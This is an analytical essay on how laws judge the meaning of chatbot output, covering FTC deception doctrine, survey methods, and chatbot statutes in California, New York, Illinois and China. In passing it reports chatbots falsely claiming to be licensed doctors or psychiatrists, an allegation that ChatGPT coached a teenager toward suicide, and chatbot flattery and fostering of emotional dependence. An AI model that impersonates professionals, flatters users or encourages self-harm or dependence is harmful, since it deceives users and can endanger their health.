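In the early 1980s Kraft was losing sales to cheaper imitation cheese slices, so it advertised that each of its Singles contained five ounces of milk. Kraft did use that much milk, but processing removed about 30 percent of the calcium, and most imitation slices had roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. *Kraft, Inc., Petitioner, v. Federal Trade Commission, Respondent* (Judge Flaum, 1992) describes a television advertisement in which a mother decides not to skimp on her daughter. She says that imitation slices use hardly any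 milk, but Kraft has five ounces: "So her little bones get calcium they need to grow."

The FTC found that the advertisement made two false claims without stating them: that a slice has as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that it has more calcium than most imitation slices. The Commission identified the features that conveyed each claim. The first was conveyed by the word "has", the repeated figure of five ounces, the word "so" linking milk to calcium, and pictures of milk filling a glass to a five-ounce mark. The commissioners relied on their own viewing of the advertisement and consulted the survey evidence only afterwards.

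Kraft had changed "has" to "is made from" and later added a caption saying that a slice had 70 percent of the calcium. The administrative judge who first heard the case found these changes too confusing and inconspicuous to remove the false impression.

On appeal, Kraft argued that the FTC should have to prove every implied claim with evidence from consumers. By definition, nobody can find an implied claim in the words alone. How people read an advertisement depends on their education and their experience of the product. Five commissioners are a poor sample of the public, and they have read the complaint, so they know which claim to look for. Kraft added that an advertiser could run a careful survey beforehand, find no false impression and still lose. Companies would then replace factual comparisons with vague, uninformative advertisements that make people feel good.

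The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument. Judge Flaum wrote that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the Commission may rely on its own reasoned analysis when a claim is "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement". The court rejected the constitutional objection because of *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. In that case, a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe costs. The Supreme Court thought the risk of deception so plain that the state did not need a survey.

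But the court also said that Kraft had a strong policy argument, and the case supports it, because experienced readers disagreed about what a second set of advertisements implied. These showed children posing for a class picture and did not mention imitation slices. The administrative judge thought they also claimed that Kraft had more calcium than its imitators, and the Commission thought they did not.

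Their disagreement concerned the less explicit advertisement, so it also fits the court's view that an implication needs evidence unless it is obvious. The FTC had already followed that approach in a case about souvenirs sold in Alaska. Its staff alleged that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made the unmarked souvenirs by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint because it could not infer this belief from looking at the souvenirs, and the staff had not shown that buyers held it.

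Kraft also disputed materiality. In one of its surveys, only 1.7 percent of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they knew about the lost calcium. The court gave more weight to another Kraft survey, in which 71 percent rated calcium as extremely or very important to their purchase. It also relied on Kraft's conduct. A television network, Kraft's advertising agency and a consumer group had raised concerns, but an executive recommended keeping the text because sales were growing. A chatbot company's internal messages could be equally useful evidence if they showed that staff knew about the fake doctors and kept them because users liked them.

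### Literal and implied falsity

The Lanham Act, a federal statute, lets businesses sue competitors for false advertising but does not let consumers sue. A plaintiff who proves that a claim is literally false need not show how consumers understood it. If the claim is true or ambiguous but misleading, the plaintiff usually needs evidence from consumers. According to Judge Flaum, courts that require this evidence do so because they have less experience with deceptive advertising than the FTC, though some courts do not require it.

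"Literal" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. In *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982), a commercial showed an athlete squeezing an orange and pouring the juice into a Tropicana carton. The Second Circuit called this literally false because Tropicana heated its juice before packing it. In *Time Warner Cable v. DIRECTV* (2007), the same court extended the category to false claims that a message necessarily implies in context. The message must have one unmistakable meaning, even if no sentence states it.

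Under that test, Emilie's reply with a licence number would probably count as literally false, because the investigator had asked about a Pennsylvania licence and the reply could hardly be read as anything but a claim to hold one. "I have seen many cases like yours" would need evidence of how users understood it, since some would take it as a claim to clinical experience and others as a remark about training data.

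### How a survey proves meaning

The usual evidence is a copy test, a survey in which people see the advertisement and answer questions about its message. The FTC also accepts expert opinion and testimony from consumers. Andrews and Maronick (1995) wrote that such outside evidence was becoming more important in FTC deception cases, although the agency does not always require it.

Counting everyone who reports the false claim exaggerates the advertisement's effect, because some people would have believed the claim anyway, some guess, and some agree with whatever the interviewer suggests. The researcher therefore shows a control group the same material without the disputed element.

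Suppose a health app's chatbot ends its answers with "Reviewed by your care team", although no person reviews them. Researchers show one conversation to 200 people, and 76 of them, or 38 percent, say that a licensed professional checked the answer. They show another 200 people the same conversation without the last line, and 28 of them, or 14 percent, say the same. The net figure is

38% − 14% = 24%.

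About a quarter of readers drew the false conclusion because of that line. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 16 and 32 percent.

Courts have not fixed a minimum percentage of respondents who must be misled. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of deception where about 15 percent of respondents thought that "the Safe Tire" promised absolute safety. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), another appeals court accepted 15 percent in a dispute over the name of a night-time antacid, having found 7.5 percent too low in a 1994 case. If the survey is sound, a net figure above 20 percent is usually enough and one below 10 percent usually is not. The 24 percent in the example would therefore probably be enough, although three quarters of readers were not misled by the line.

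Opponents mostly attack how the researchers obtained the figure. They may object that a question was leading. "Did a licensed professional check this answer?" suggests a possibility that "Who or what produced this answer?" leaves out. The respondents may not be users of the product, or they may read closely a page that real users would skim. In the Kraft case, the Commission discounted one of Kraft's studies partly because it offered respondents too few possible answers.

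The choice of control can change the result just as much. If the researchers replaced "Reviewed by your care team" with "An AI wrote this answer", far fewer than 14 percent of the control group would think a professional had checked it. The net figure would rise, but part of the increase would come from the new disclosure. If they left a photograph of a nurse in both versions, the subtraction would remove any effect of the photograph, even if it helped mislead people.

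Judge Flaum observed that the FTC and advertisers kept arguing about survey methods, and he advised the agency to adopt a consistent position. A legislature could avoid much of this arguing by specifying the survey questions, the type of control and the minimum net figure in the law. Companies could then run the same survey before launch and know what the result would mean.

Surveys about chatbots are also limited because they measure only how people understand the conversations they read. To estimate how often a chatbot misleads its users, researchers would need a random sample of conversations and a control version of each. Testing 50 conversations with 200 people for each version would require 20,000 respondents. It is more practical to survey people about a few phrases that recur in many conversations, such as the line about the care team, and count how often the chatbot uses them.

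### Health titles in California

California's act on AI and health titles, AB 489, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. The boards that license doctors, psychologists and other health workers enforce it and can seek court orders against violations.

The act omits two elements of the FTC's test. A false implication that a licensed person is answering violates the act even if it affects no one's decisions. The California Legislature also did not specify who must understand the implication, or how many people. A board could borrow the reasonable-consumer standard from advertising law, but the act does not require this. It is uncertain how much a court would defer to a board's own reading of an ambiguous conversation. The *Kraft* court deferred to the FTC because of the agency's experience with deceptive advertising. Medical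 boards have experience with misleading titles, but their expertise is mainly in medicine.

The clause on human professionals also requires a "term, letter, or phrase" that carries the implication. A cartoon doctor with a stethoscope might convince as many users as the letters "M.D.", but a picture alone would not satisfy the act's wording. The FTC could consider the picture, as it did the glass of milk in Kraft's advertisement. That advertisement would have been much harder to condemn from the script alone.

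Several authorities have acted against companies over similar claims. In February 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's. The company paid $193,000. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies came out of a state task force. White reported that the task force had been looking for chatbots posing as licensed professionals since February 2026.

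DoNotPay made its claims in its own marketing, whereas Pennsylvania relied on what a character said in conversation and on the state's medical licensing law. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (CBS News, 2026) describes a private lawsuit over the advice itself, which a law against false titles does not cover. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that another California bill, SB 903, would ban companies from advertising chatbots as therapy.

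### When an answer is an advertisement

Whether a chatbot's answer counts as advertising affects who can sue and how much constitutional protection the answer has. The Lanham Act covers only commercial advertising or promotion. The FTC's power over deceptive practices is wider and includes what a salesperson tells a customer. American courts allow more regulation of commercial speech than of other speech. To identify commercial speech, they consider whether the message looks like an advertisement, refers to a particular product, and comes from a speaker with an economic motive.

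If a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that a vitamin sold there cures flu, the law can treat that answer as it would the same claim from a sales assistant. A general chatbot's answer about the French Revolution is not an advertisement just because the user pays for a subscription.

Paid recommendations inside a chatbot are advertisements, but users may not recognise them. The FTC's (2016) statement on advertisements that resemble other content treats a message's format as part of the net impression it gives. A sponsored recommendation that looks like neutral advice could therefore be deceptive even if all its claims about the product were true. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, already lists advertising in chatbots among the emerging uses of language models.

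A chatbot's false statements about itself are harder to classify. "I am a licensed psychiatrist" describes the service the user is receiving and may persuade the user to continue. But the company did not choose the sentence to promote its product, and may have instructed the model not to produce it. The FTC could reasonably treat it as a misrepresentation about the service. A competitor suing under the Lanham Act would have a harder time, because courts generally require promotion that reaches a substantial part of the market, and a private conversation reaches one person.

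The UK's advertising self-regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), applies its code to advertisements for AI assistants but not to what the assistants do, according to its *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*. It advises companies not to imply in ads that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, but it cannot act if the chatbot makes the same claim in conversation. California covers both by regulating terms in a system's "advertising or functionality", and drafters elsewhere could do the same.

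### A regulator's semantic classifier

The ASA already uses semantic classifiers to look for advertisements that break its rules. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites. Machine learning models, increasingly including large language models, then select those relevant to a topic or likely to break a rule. Each week, the ASA's experts receive a list of these advertisements with explanations of the possible problems and decide whether to act.

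The system processed 28 million advertisements in 2024 and 59.6 million in 2025. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* reports that data science identified the cases behind 68 of its 298 formal rulings in 2025, or 23 percent.

The most informative error rates come from a trial on alcohol advertising described in the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025). A language model received the alcohol section of the advertising code, examples from past rulings and other principles that ASA staff use. It judged the text and images of nearly 6,000 advertisements and gave a reason for each flag. Experts reviewed every flagged advertisement and a sample of the others. They estimated the model's precision at about 40 percent and its recall at about 65 percent.

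The ASA put about 2 percent of alcohol advertisements in the "very likely non-compliant" category and another 2 percent in the borderline one. At that rate, about 240 of 6,000 advertisements would have possible problems. A model with these error rates would find 156 of them, miss 84, and also flag 234 acceptable advertisements. Staff would then have 390 advertisements to read instead of 6,000, but if a regulator fined companies on the basis of the flags alone, most of the fines would be mistaken.

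The model did best on the more definite rules. It flagged the drink slogan "Gentle on the Waistline" as a banned health claim, and the experts agreed. An ad with the slogan "The night of your life", flying underwear and a cartoon animal was harder to judge. The model flagged it as possibly linking alcohol with sexual success and appealing to children, while the experts said only that it needed further investigation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) found a similar pattern in how well language models detect undisclosed advertising by influencers. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93, but performance fell by more than 10 points on ambiguous posts.

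The number of violations a regulator finds also depends on what it looks for. After the ASA ruled against several airlines for implying that flying was sustainable, it monitored about 140,000 ads by air travel companies. The ASA's *Clearing the air* reports that only five ignored the rulings, all from one advertiser. The monitoring system looked for claims similar to those in the rulings, so the result is good evidence that airlines stopped using that language, but weaker evidence that they stopped implying the same thing in other words.

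Only 319 of 362,000 travel agent advertisements made any environmental claim, according to the ASA's *Snapshot report environmental claims in travel agent ads*. The ASA judged 67 percent of those 319 likely to break the rules, which is about 214 advertisements, or 0.06 percent of the total. A chatbot company could report a similarly small violation rate across all conversations even if most of its answers about medical qualifications were false.

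### Language models in place of respondents

The ASA compares its model with the judgement of its own experts. The FTC's test, however, depends on what consumers understand, and experts may read an advertisement differently. In *Evaluating AI Models for Food and Alcohol Advertisement Classification Against Human Benchmarks*, Gitu, Cerina and colleagues (2026) had 600 crowd workers, three dieticians and four AI models label 1,000 Facebook advertisements from major Belgian brands. The models can therefore be compared with both the public and specialists. But the labels described features of the advertisements, so the study did not test whether a model can replace a survey about an implied claim.

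Such a replacement would solve the problem of the 20,000 respondents, because a model could answer the survey questions for every conversation in the sample. But the model would have to reproduce the spread of human answers as well as the most common one. In the care-team example, 62 percent of the people who saw the disputed line did not report the false claim. If a model always gave the majority answer, the results would show that nobody was misled, with a net figure of zero instead of 24 percent.

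In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found this kind of narrowing when they asked ChatGPT to answer political survey questions as various imaginary people. Its average answers were close to those of real Americans, but its answers varied less from person to person and changed with small differences in the prompt. Today's models are much more capable, so the size of the error may have changed. A regulator could measure it by surveying people about a random sample of conversations, putting the same questions to the model, and comparing the net figures before using the model on the remaining conversations.

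## Chatbot statutes: self-harm, emotional dependence and professional advice

Since 2025, several legislatures have written laws specifically for chatbots, mostly after reports of users who harmed themselves, became attached to an artificial companion or relied on a chatbot for professional help. These laws differ most in what an enforcer has to prove. Some require proof only that the chatbot produced certain content, while others require proof of an effect on the user, the purpose of the service or the company's lack of a required procedure.

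### California's duty to keep a protocol

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond like a human, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Its self-harm clause requires operators to have a protocol rather than banning the content itself. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator may offer such a chatbot only if it "maintains a protocol for preventing the production of" suicidal or "self-harm content". As part of the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and it must publish details of the protocol on its website.

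The violation is therefore running the chatbot without a protocol. Suppose company A has a protocol and follows it, but its chatbot still encourages one user to cut himself. Company B has no protocol, but its chatbot has never given a harmful answer. Company B has broken the law and company A probably has not, though the reverse would be true if the law banned the harmful content itself.

A procedural duty suits a system that writes a new answer each time. The company can find out before launch whether it complies, an inspector can ask to see the document, and one random failure does not put a careful company in breach. But a person hurt by that failure may have no claim under the act, and a company can meet a loosely worded duty with a document that achieves little. SB 243 sets no standard for how effective a protocol must be. A court could decide that a company does not "maintain" a protocol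 it ignores, but the text offers little guidance on a protocol that works half the time.

The company still has to interpret language. The act does not define "self-harm content", and crisis counsellors routinely ask people directly whether they are thinking about suicide. A company that blocked every mention of suicide would comply with the clause, but its chatbot would be less useful to someone in danger. The referral duty also depends on what the user means, since "I can't do this any more" may refer to a marriage or to staying alive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* summarises an earlier draft, which required only a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that users expressed. The final version also covers what the chatbot says, so a company must classify both sides of the conversation.

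Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The act does not define what counts as one violation. Someone injured after 200 conversations with a chatbot that had no protocol could argue for $200,000, and the company could answer that failing to write one document was a single violation, for which it owed $1,000.

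From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the recall of the classifier that triggers the referrals, meaning the share of at-risk users it catches. If 10,000 users express suicidal thoughts and the classifier catches 80 percent, the operator reports 8,000 referrals and 2,000 people are missed. If 20,000 users do so and it catches 40 percent, the operator still reports 8,000 referrals, but 12,000 people are missed. The act limits the report to a short list of items that does not include recall. According to a late bill analysis for the California Legislature, the bill lost some supporters after amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting.

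### Adam's Law: a list of meanings and a duty of care

California has since listed meanings that chatbots used by children must not express. Governor Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in discussions about the bill, and OpenAI supported the final version.

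*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties start on 1 July. The law keeps SB 243's protocol clause but deletes that act's protections for known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no later date for the deletion, so those protections appear to end six months before their replacements begin.

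The full text of SB 1119, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires operators that admit children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour. These include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in the child, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". To prove a violation, a prosecutor would have to show that the chatbot behaved, or was likely to behave, in one of these ways, and that the operator's precautions were inadequate. A single bad answer would be evidence on both points but would not be enough to prove that the precautions were inadequate.

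The drafting is more precise than SB 243's in one important place. The crisis protocol must deal with the risk of a statement that "promotes" suicide or self-harm, so the prohibition clearly does not cover a chatbot asking a child about suicidal thoughts. Other items will be difficult to apply. "You can always talk to me" might encourage emotional reliance, while "You can always talk to me, but have you told your sister?" probably does not. The flattery clause requires two judgements of degree. If a 12-year-old shares a first poem and the chatbot calls it brilliant, one reviewer may see ordinary kindness and another may see excessive praise, and the law contains no example for comparison.

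Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children and their parents can sue only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. SB 243's $1,000 minimum does not apply to these claims.

The California Legislature also brought back outside audits, starting by 2029, although companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Auditors must report whether the company followed its own policies and how it tested its precautions. A company that tested its chatbot only with public benchmarks must explain why. This is more demanding than SB 243's protocol because someone outside the company will look for evidence that the precautions work.

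### New York's natural-person test

New York lawmakers first tried to ban professional advice by chatbots directly. As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263* (2025) barred a company that runs a chatbot from letting it provide "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice "if taken by a natural person". The bill covered law, medicine, pharmacy, nursing, psychology, engineering and several other professions. People who suffered losses could sue, and the company could not escape liability just by telling users they were talking to a machine.

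The bill defines the forbidden content by comparison. A reader has to imagine an unlicensed person giving the same answer and decide whether New York law would punish that person. Three example answers show how well this test works.

Suppose a user asks what ibuprofen is, and the chatbot replies that it is a drug that reduces pain, fever and inflammation. The reply is information, and arguably substantive, but it is almost certainly lawful because an unlicensed neighbour could say the same without committing a crime. Its lawfulness is less certain if the user has just described a swollen knee and asked what to take for it, because the same reply then works as a recommendation.

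In the next example, a parent tells a chatbot a child's age, weight and kidney condition and asks how much ibuprofen to give, and the chatbot calculates a dose. This is the most likely violation of the three, because New York's definition of medical practice includes treating and prescribing for a person's condition. But grandparents recommend doses of common painkillers every day and nobody prosecutes them. The bill does not specify whether the imagined unlicensed person is a grandparent or a stranger who is paid to answer thousands of such questions a day.

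A template letter asking a landlord for repairs is the hardest case. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, to keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms with instructions. The judges accepted that a book addressed to the general public did not give legal advice to a particular person. A letter with blanks for the names and the repair resembles a page of that book. But a chatbot will usually fill in the blanks, cite the law on habitable housing and, if asked, advise the tenant on whether to withhold rent. It is then advising a particular person about a particular dispute. The bill does not specify which addition makes the letter unlawful.

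Critics focused on this uncertainty. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, objected that the bill's title referred to "impersonating" professionals, while its main clause did not require a false claim. The bill also did not define "substantive" or explain whether a company "permits" an answer that it tried to prevent. Roberts expected companies to disable or limit features that come close to legal help, which would hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, adds the example of a chatbot in a hospital's patient portal. Licensed staff are involved in the patient's care, but the software still selects information for each patient.

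*New York Senate Bill Would Bar AI Chatbots* (El-Yaouti, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to stop businesses from misleading people seeking professional guidance. Mondaq's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* describes the sponsors' wider aim as keeping unlicensed "digital practice" from displacing the judgement of regulated professionals. A New York State Bar Association committee backed the original bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). A wrong dose is just as dangerous when the chatbot discloses that it is software, which is a good reason to cover more than impersonation, but this better supports a rule about individual doses than one about every substantive response.

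### How impersonation replaced advice

The sponsors then amended the bill. Under the 26 May 2026 version of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 7263-A* (2025), a company must not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be unlawful for a person. The bill no longer mentions substantive responses. This version allows all three sample answers, even if the dose is wrong, when the chatbot gives them as a chatbot, but may prohibit them when it gives them as "Dr Emilie". This is close to the narrow law against false representation that Roberts had recommended, and to the rules on claiming a medical licence.

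In the other chamber, the sponsors changed the bill over successive drafts. The original draft, on the page for the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), banned "any medical or psychological advice", which would probably have covered the dose no matter who the reader imagined was giving it. *Assembly Bill 6545-B* (2025) banned impersonation instead, whether or not the company knew about it. *Assembly Bill 6545-C* (2025) added the word "knowingly" and an exception for impersonation that results from a user "intentionally circumventing the terms of service" or the company's safeguards.

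Both changes would make enforcement harder. The bill presumes that companies know a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession, so they would dispute whether they knew it was posing as a professional. A company that never examined its conversations might say it did not know. The exception has a bigger weakness, because companies write their own terms of service. If the terms forbade users from creating or questioning medical characters, the company could argue that an investigator who asked a character for its licence number had circumvented them. A better exception would cover users who defeat a technical safeguard, but not those who only breach the terms of service.

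Neither version is law. The May version would let the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day, and it dropped the right of injured users to sue. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the same week lawmakers adjourned, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) lists it as still in that committee. If it doesn't pass before the two-year session ends at the end of 2026, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. A separate bill restricting chatbots that talk to minors did pass and went to Governor Hochul in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

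### Illinois and the purpose of a service

Since August 2025, Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806) has allowed nobody to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The enforcer has to establish what the service is for, and the wording of any single answer is only part of the evidence.

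"Write down the worrying thought, then list the evidence for and against it" is a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. It is lawful in a self-help workbook, because the act exempts public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy". If an app advertised as an AI therapist gives the same instruction, its company is offering therapy without a licensed professional. A general chatbot might suggest the exercise to a user who mentions being anxious about an exam. Its company probably does not provide the service to treat mental health, but a regulator could decide otherwise after reading its marketing or its instructions to the model. A semantic classifier given only the sentence could not distinguish these cases.

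The act has stricter rules for licensed therapists who use AI. They may not let it interact with clients in "therapeutic communication", meaning communication in a clinical or professional setting intended to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern. The definition includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. Therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, this ban could stop a therapist from using software to flag suicidal messages from clients, although California requires companion chatbot operators to respond to such messages.

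The Illinois act covers more than the impersonation of professionals that its backers described. In the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025), Representative Hernandez drew a comparison with a patient whose stomach pain is diagnosed by a fake doctor or "some chatbot imitating a real doctor". But an app can violate the act even if it states on every page that it is software and has no licence. The title of the regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), describes the act more accurately. After a hearing, the regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, taking account of the harm. The act does not give users a right to sue.

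### Definitions that depend on the user's belief

Definitions of a regulated chatbot vary as much as the prohibitions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, compared state and federal proposals in early 2026. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, sorted them into 11 types, from any system that simulates conversation to tools built for therapy. Four of the types require very different evidence:

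| What the definition turns on | Example | The system is covered if | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | California SB 243 | it can simulate a social relationship, however the company markets it | Tests of the system |
| Behaviour | New York S-3008C | it remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions and keeps up personal dialogue | Conversation records |
| Intent | The federal GUARD Act | the developer designed or marketed it to simulate a relationship | Marketing and internal documents |
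| User's belief | Pennsylvania HB 2100, Louisiana SB 5 | it talks like a therapist and creates a reasonable belief that it is providing mental health treatment | Surveys of users |

If a widower talks every evening to a general assistant with a memory, the assistant probably meets the capability definition. It meets the behaviour definition only if it asks him questions of its own, and it falls outside the intent definition if the company designed and sold it for office work. Whether it counts as a mental health chatbot under the Pennsylvania bill depends on how it talks to him about his grief and how a reasonable user would interpret that.

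The reasonable-belief approach would let an enforcer use controlled surveys, as in advertising law, and would give disclaimers some effect. Its weakness is that people can depend on something they do not mistake for treatment. If every user of an app understands that it is not therapy, but half of them stop seeing their therapists anyway, the definition would not cover the app.

Penalties also vary. Most of the proposals in *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) rely on attorneys general and civil fines, but a Tennessee bill would make some chatbot behaviour a class A felony. A vague definition does much more harm when a wrong guess about what it covers can lead to prison.

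### China's ban on inducing dependence

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the state news agency Xinhua (2026) described them as an attempt to curb emotional dependency on companion bots. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools, among others (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

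Article 8 contains the main prohibitions. Providers must not generate content that "encourages, glorifies, or implies self-harm or suicide", in the law firm's English version. This rule depends on what the content means, and it is broader than the Californian wording. Listeners might disagree about whether a song about a friend's suicide glorifies it or mourns it, and almost any discussion of the subject could be said to imply it. The same item mentions damage to users' physical health, which could be a separate element or just a description of why such content is harmful.

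The prohibition on dependence concerns an effect on the user, but three English accounts differ on what that effect is. Latham & Watkins join three elements with "and": "excessively catering to users", inducing dependency or addiction, and damaging real relationships. Just Security, a law and policy site, treats dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. The World Internet Conference's summary refers to dependency that "could distort" real relationships. Under the first version, a regulator would have to prove that a user's friendships or marriage had suffered, whereas under the third a plausible risk would be enough. All three are unofficial paraphrases, and only the Chinese text is binding.

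Nobody can detect emotional dependence by reading one answer. "I missed you today" is harmless from a chatbot that someone uses once a week, but may contribute to dependence in someone who has stopped answering calls from friends. Heavy use does not prove that the chatbot induced dependence either, since people may use companion chatbots more because they are already lonely.

An experiment could estimate how much dependence a chatbot's constant praise causes. Suppose researchers randomly give 1,000 people a companion chatbot that praises them constantly and another 1,000 a plainer version. After three months, 180 people in the first group and 120 in the second score as dependent on a questionnaire. The praise then accounts for about 60 of the 180 cases, or a third. That would be good evidence for ordering the company to change its design, but poor evidence for one dependent user suing for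 damages, because the praise probably made no difference in two cases out of three. Prohibitions on effects like this are therefore better enforced by a regulator who can study the whole service than through individual claims.

Other articles regulate the provider's purpose or procedures. Providers must not design a service to replace real social interaction or to control users psychologically, which a regulator could investigate through design documents. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder that the content comes from AI. If the provider detects a threat to someone's life, it must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Compliance with these duties is much easier to check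 than compliance with Article 8, although "signs of excessive dependence" raises the same difficulty to a lesser degree.

Fines are low, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop taking new users or to suspend the service, which would cost a large provider far more.

Chinese scholars have also criticised the definitions. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the core concepts should have a general definition followed by a list of examples, and that users' mental condition should count in deciding who needs special protection. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin describes the American approach as a procedural defence against extreme cases such as suicide, and the Chinese one as an effort to build social values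 into the product. That was a fair description of SB 243, but Adam's Law, with its clauses on flattery and emotional reliance, has since brought California considerably closer to Article 8, at least for children.

### The attorneys general and "sycophantic" outputs

In December 2025, 42 American attorneys general warned OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might already violate state law. They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, and to let independent auditors examine the models and publish the results without the company's approval. They also asked the companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs, and to directly notify users who had been exposed to harmful ones.

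These duties are procedural, but a company cannot carry them out until it has decided what to look for. Neither "delusional" nor "sycophantic" has an established legal meaning. "Delusional" could refer to a chatbot's own false statements, or to answers that strengthen a user's false beliefs. An auditor would look for the first by checking facts and for the second by following what happened to the user over a long conversation. Whether an answer is "sycophantic" depends on how it compares with the truth. A reviewer judging the reply "Your business plan is excellent" has to assess the plan as well, because the praise may be accurate.

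Sycophancy can be measured in some settings. A tester can submit the same essay many times, half the time as the user's own work and half as a stranger's, and compare the marks. If the essay averages 8 out of 10 as the user's work and 7 as a stranger's, the extra point is a reasonable measure of flattery. The attorneys general's letter does not specify how large a difference would be unlawful. A teacher might show the same bias out of tact, so the attorneys general would need to explain why a difference of one point is acceptable and three is not. Until they do, each company will write its own definition and can choose one that its model already meets.

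No attorney general appears to have brought a case that depends on either word. Pennsylvania's action against Character Technologies relies on medical licensing law, under which the state can point to a specific false claim. The flattery clause in Adam's Law is the closest to an enforceable version of the letter, but it protects only children and does not apply until July 2027. For adults, a state would have to use its general consumer protection law and prove that the chatbot's praise was deceptive or unfair.

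## Deepfake laws and the constitutional limits on rules about meaning

American courts can block a law on AI output even if they approve of its aim, because the Constitution limits how a state may regulate speech. Opponents of rules about meaning object that the rules regulate speech by its content and that people cannot tell what they forbid. Judges have upheld both objections against laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, and their rulings show which phrases put a law at risk.

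### Content and vagueness

A law is content-based if officials have to consider what a message conveys to decide whether the law applies. Nearly all meaning-based rules are content-based. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

Defamation, fraud and a few other long-recognised categories of speech fall outside First Amendment protection, and ordinary advertising receives less of it. But a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about holding the Medal of Honor, as a member of a California water board had done at a public meeting. A state could more easily ban a chatbot's false claim to hold a medical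 licence, because users may rely on the claim when deciding on treatment, which makes it closer to fraud.

The vagueness objection comes from the constitutional right to due process. A law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if its wording lets officials enforce it as they please. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. They are especially strict when a law restricts speech, because people who are unsure what it forbids will also hold back speech that the state never meant to ban.

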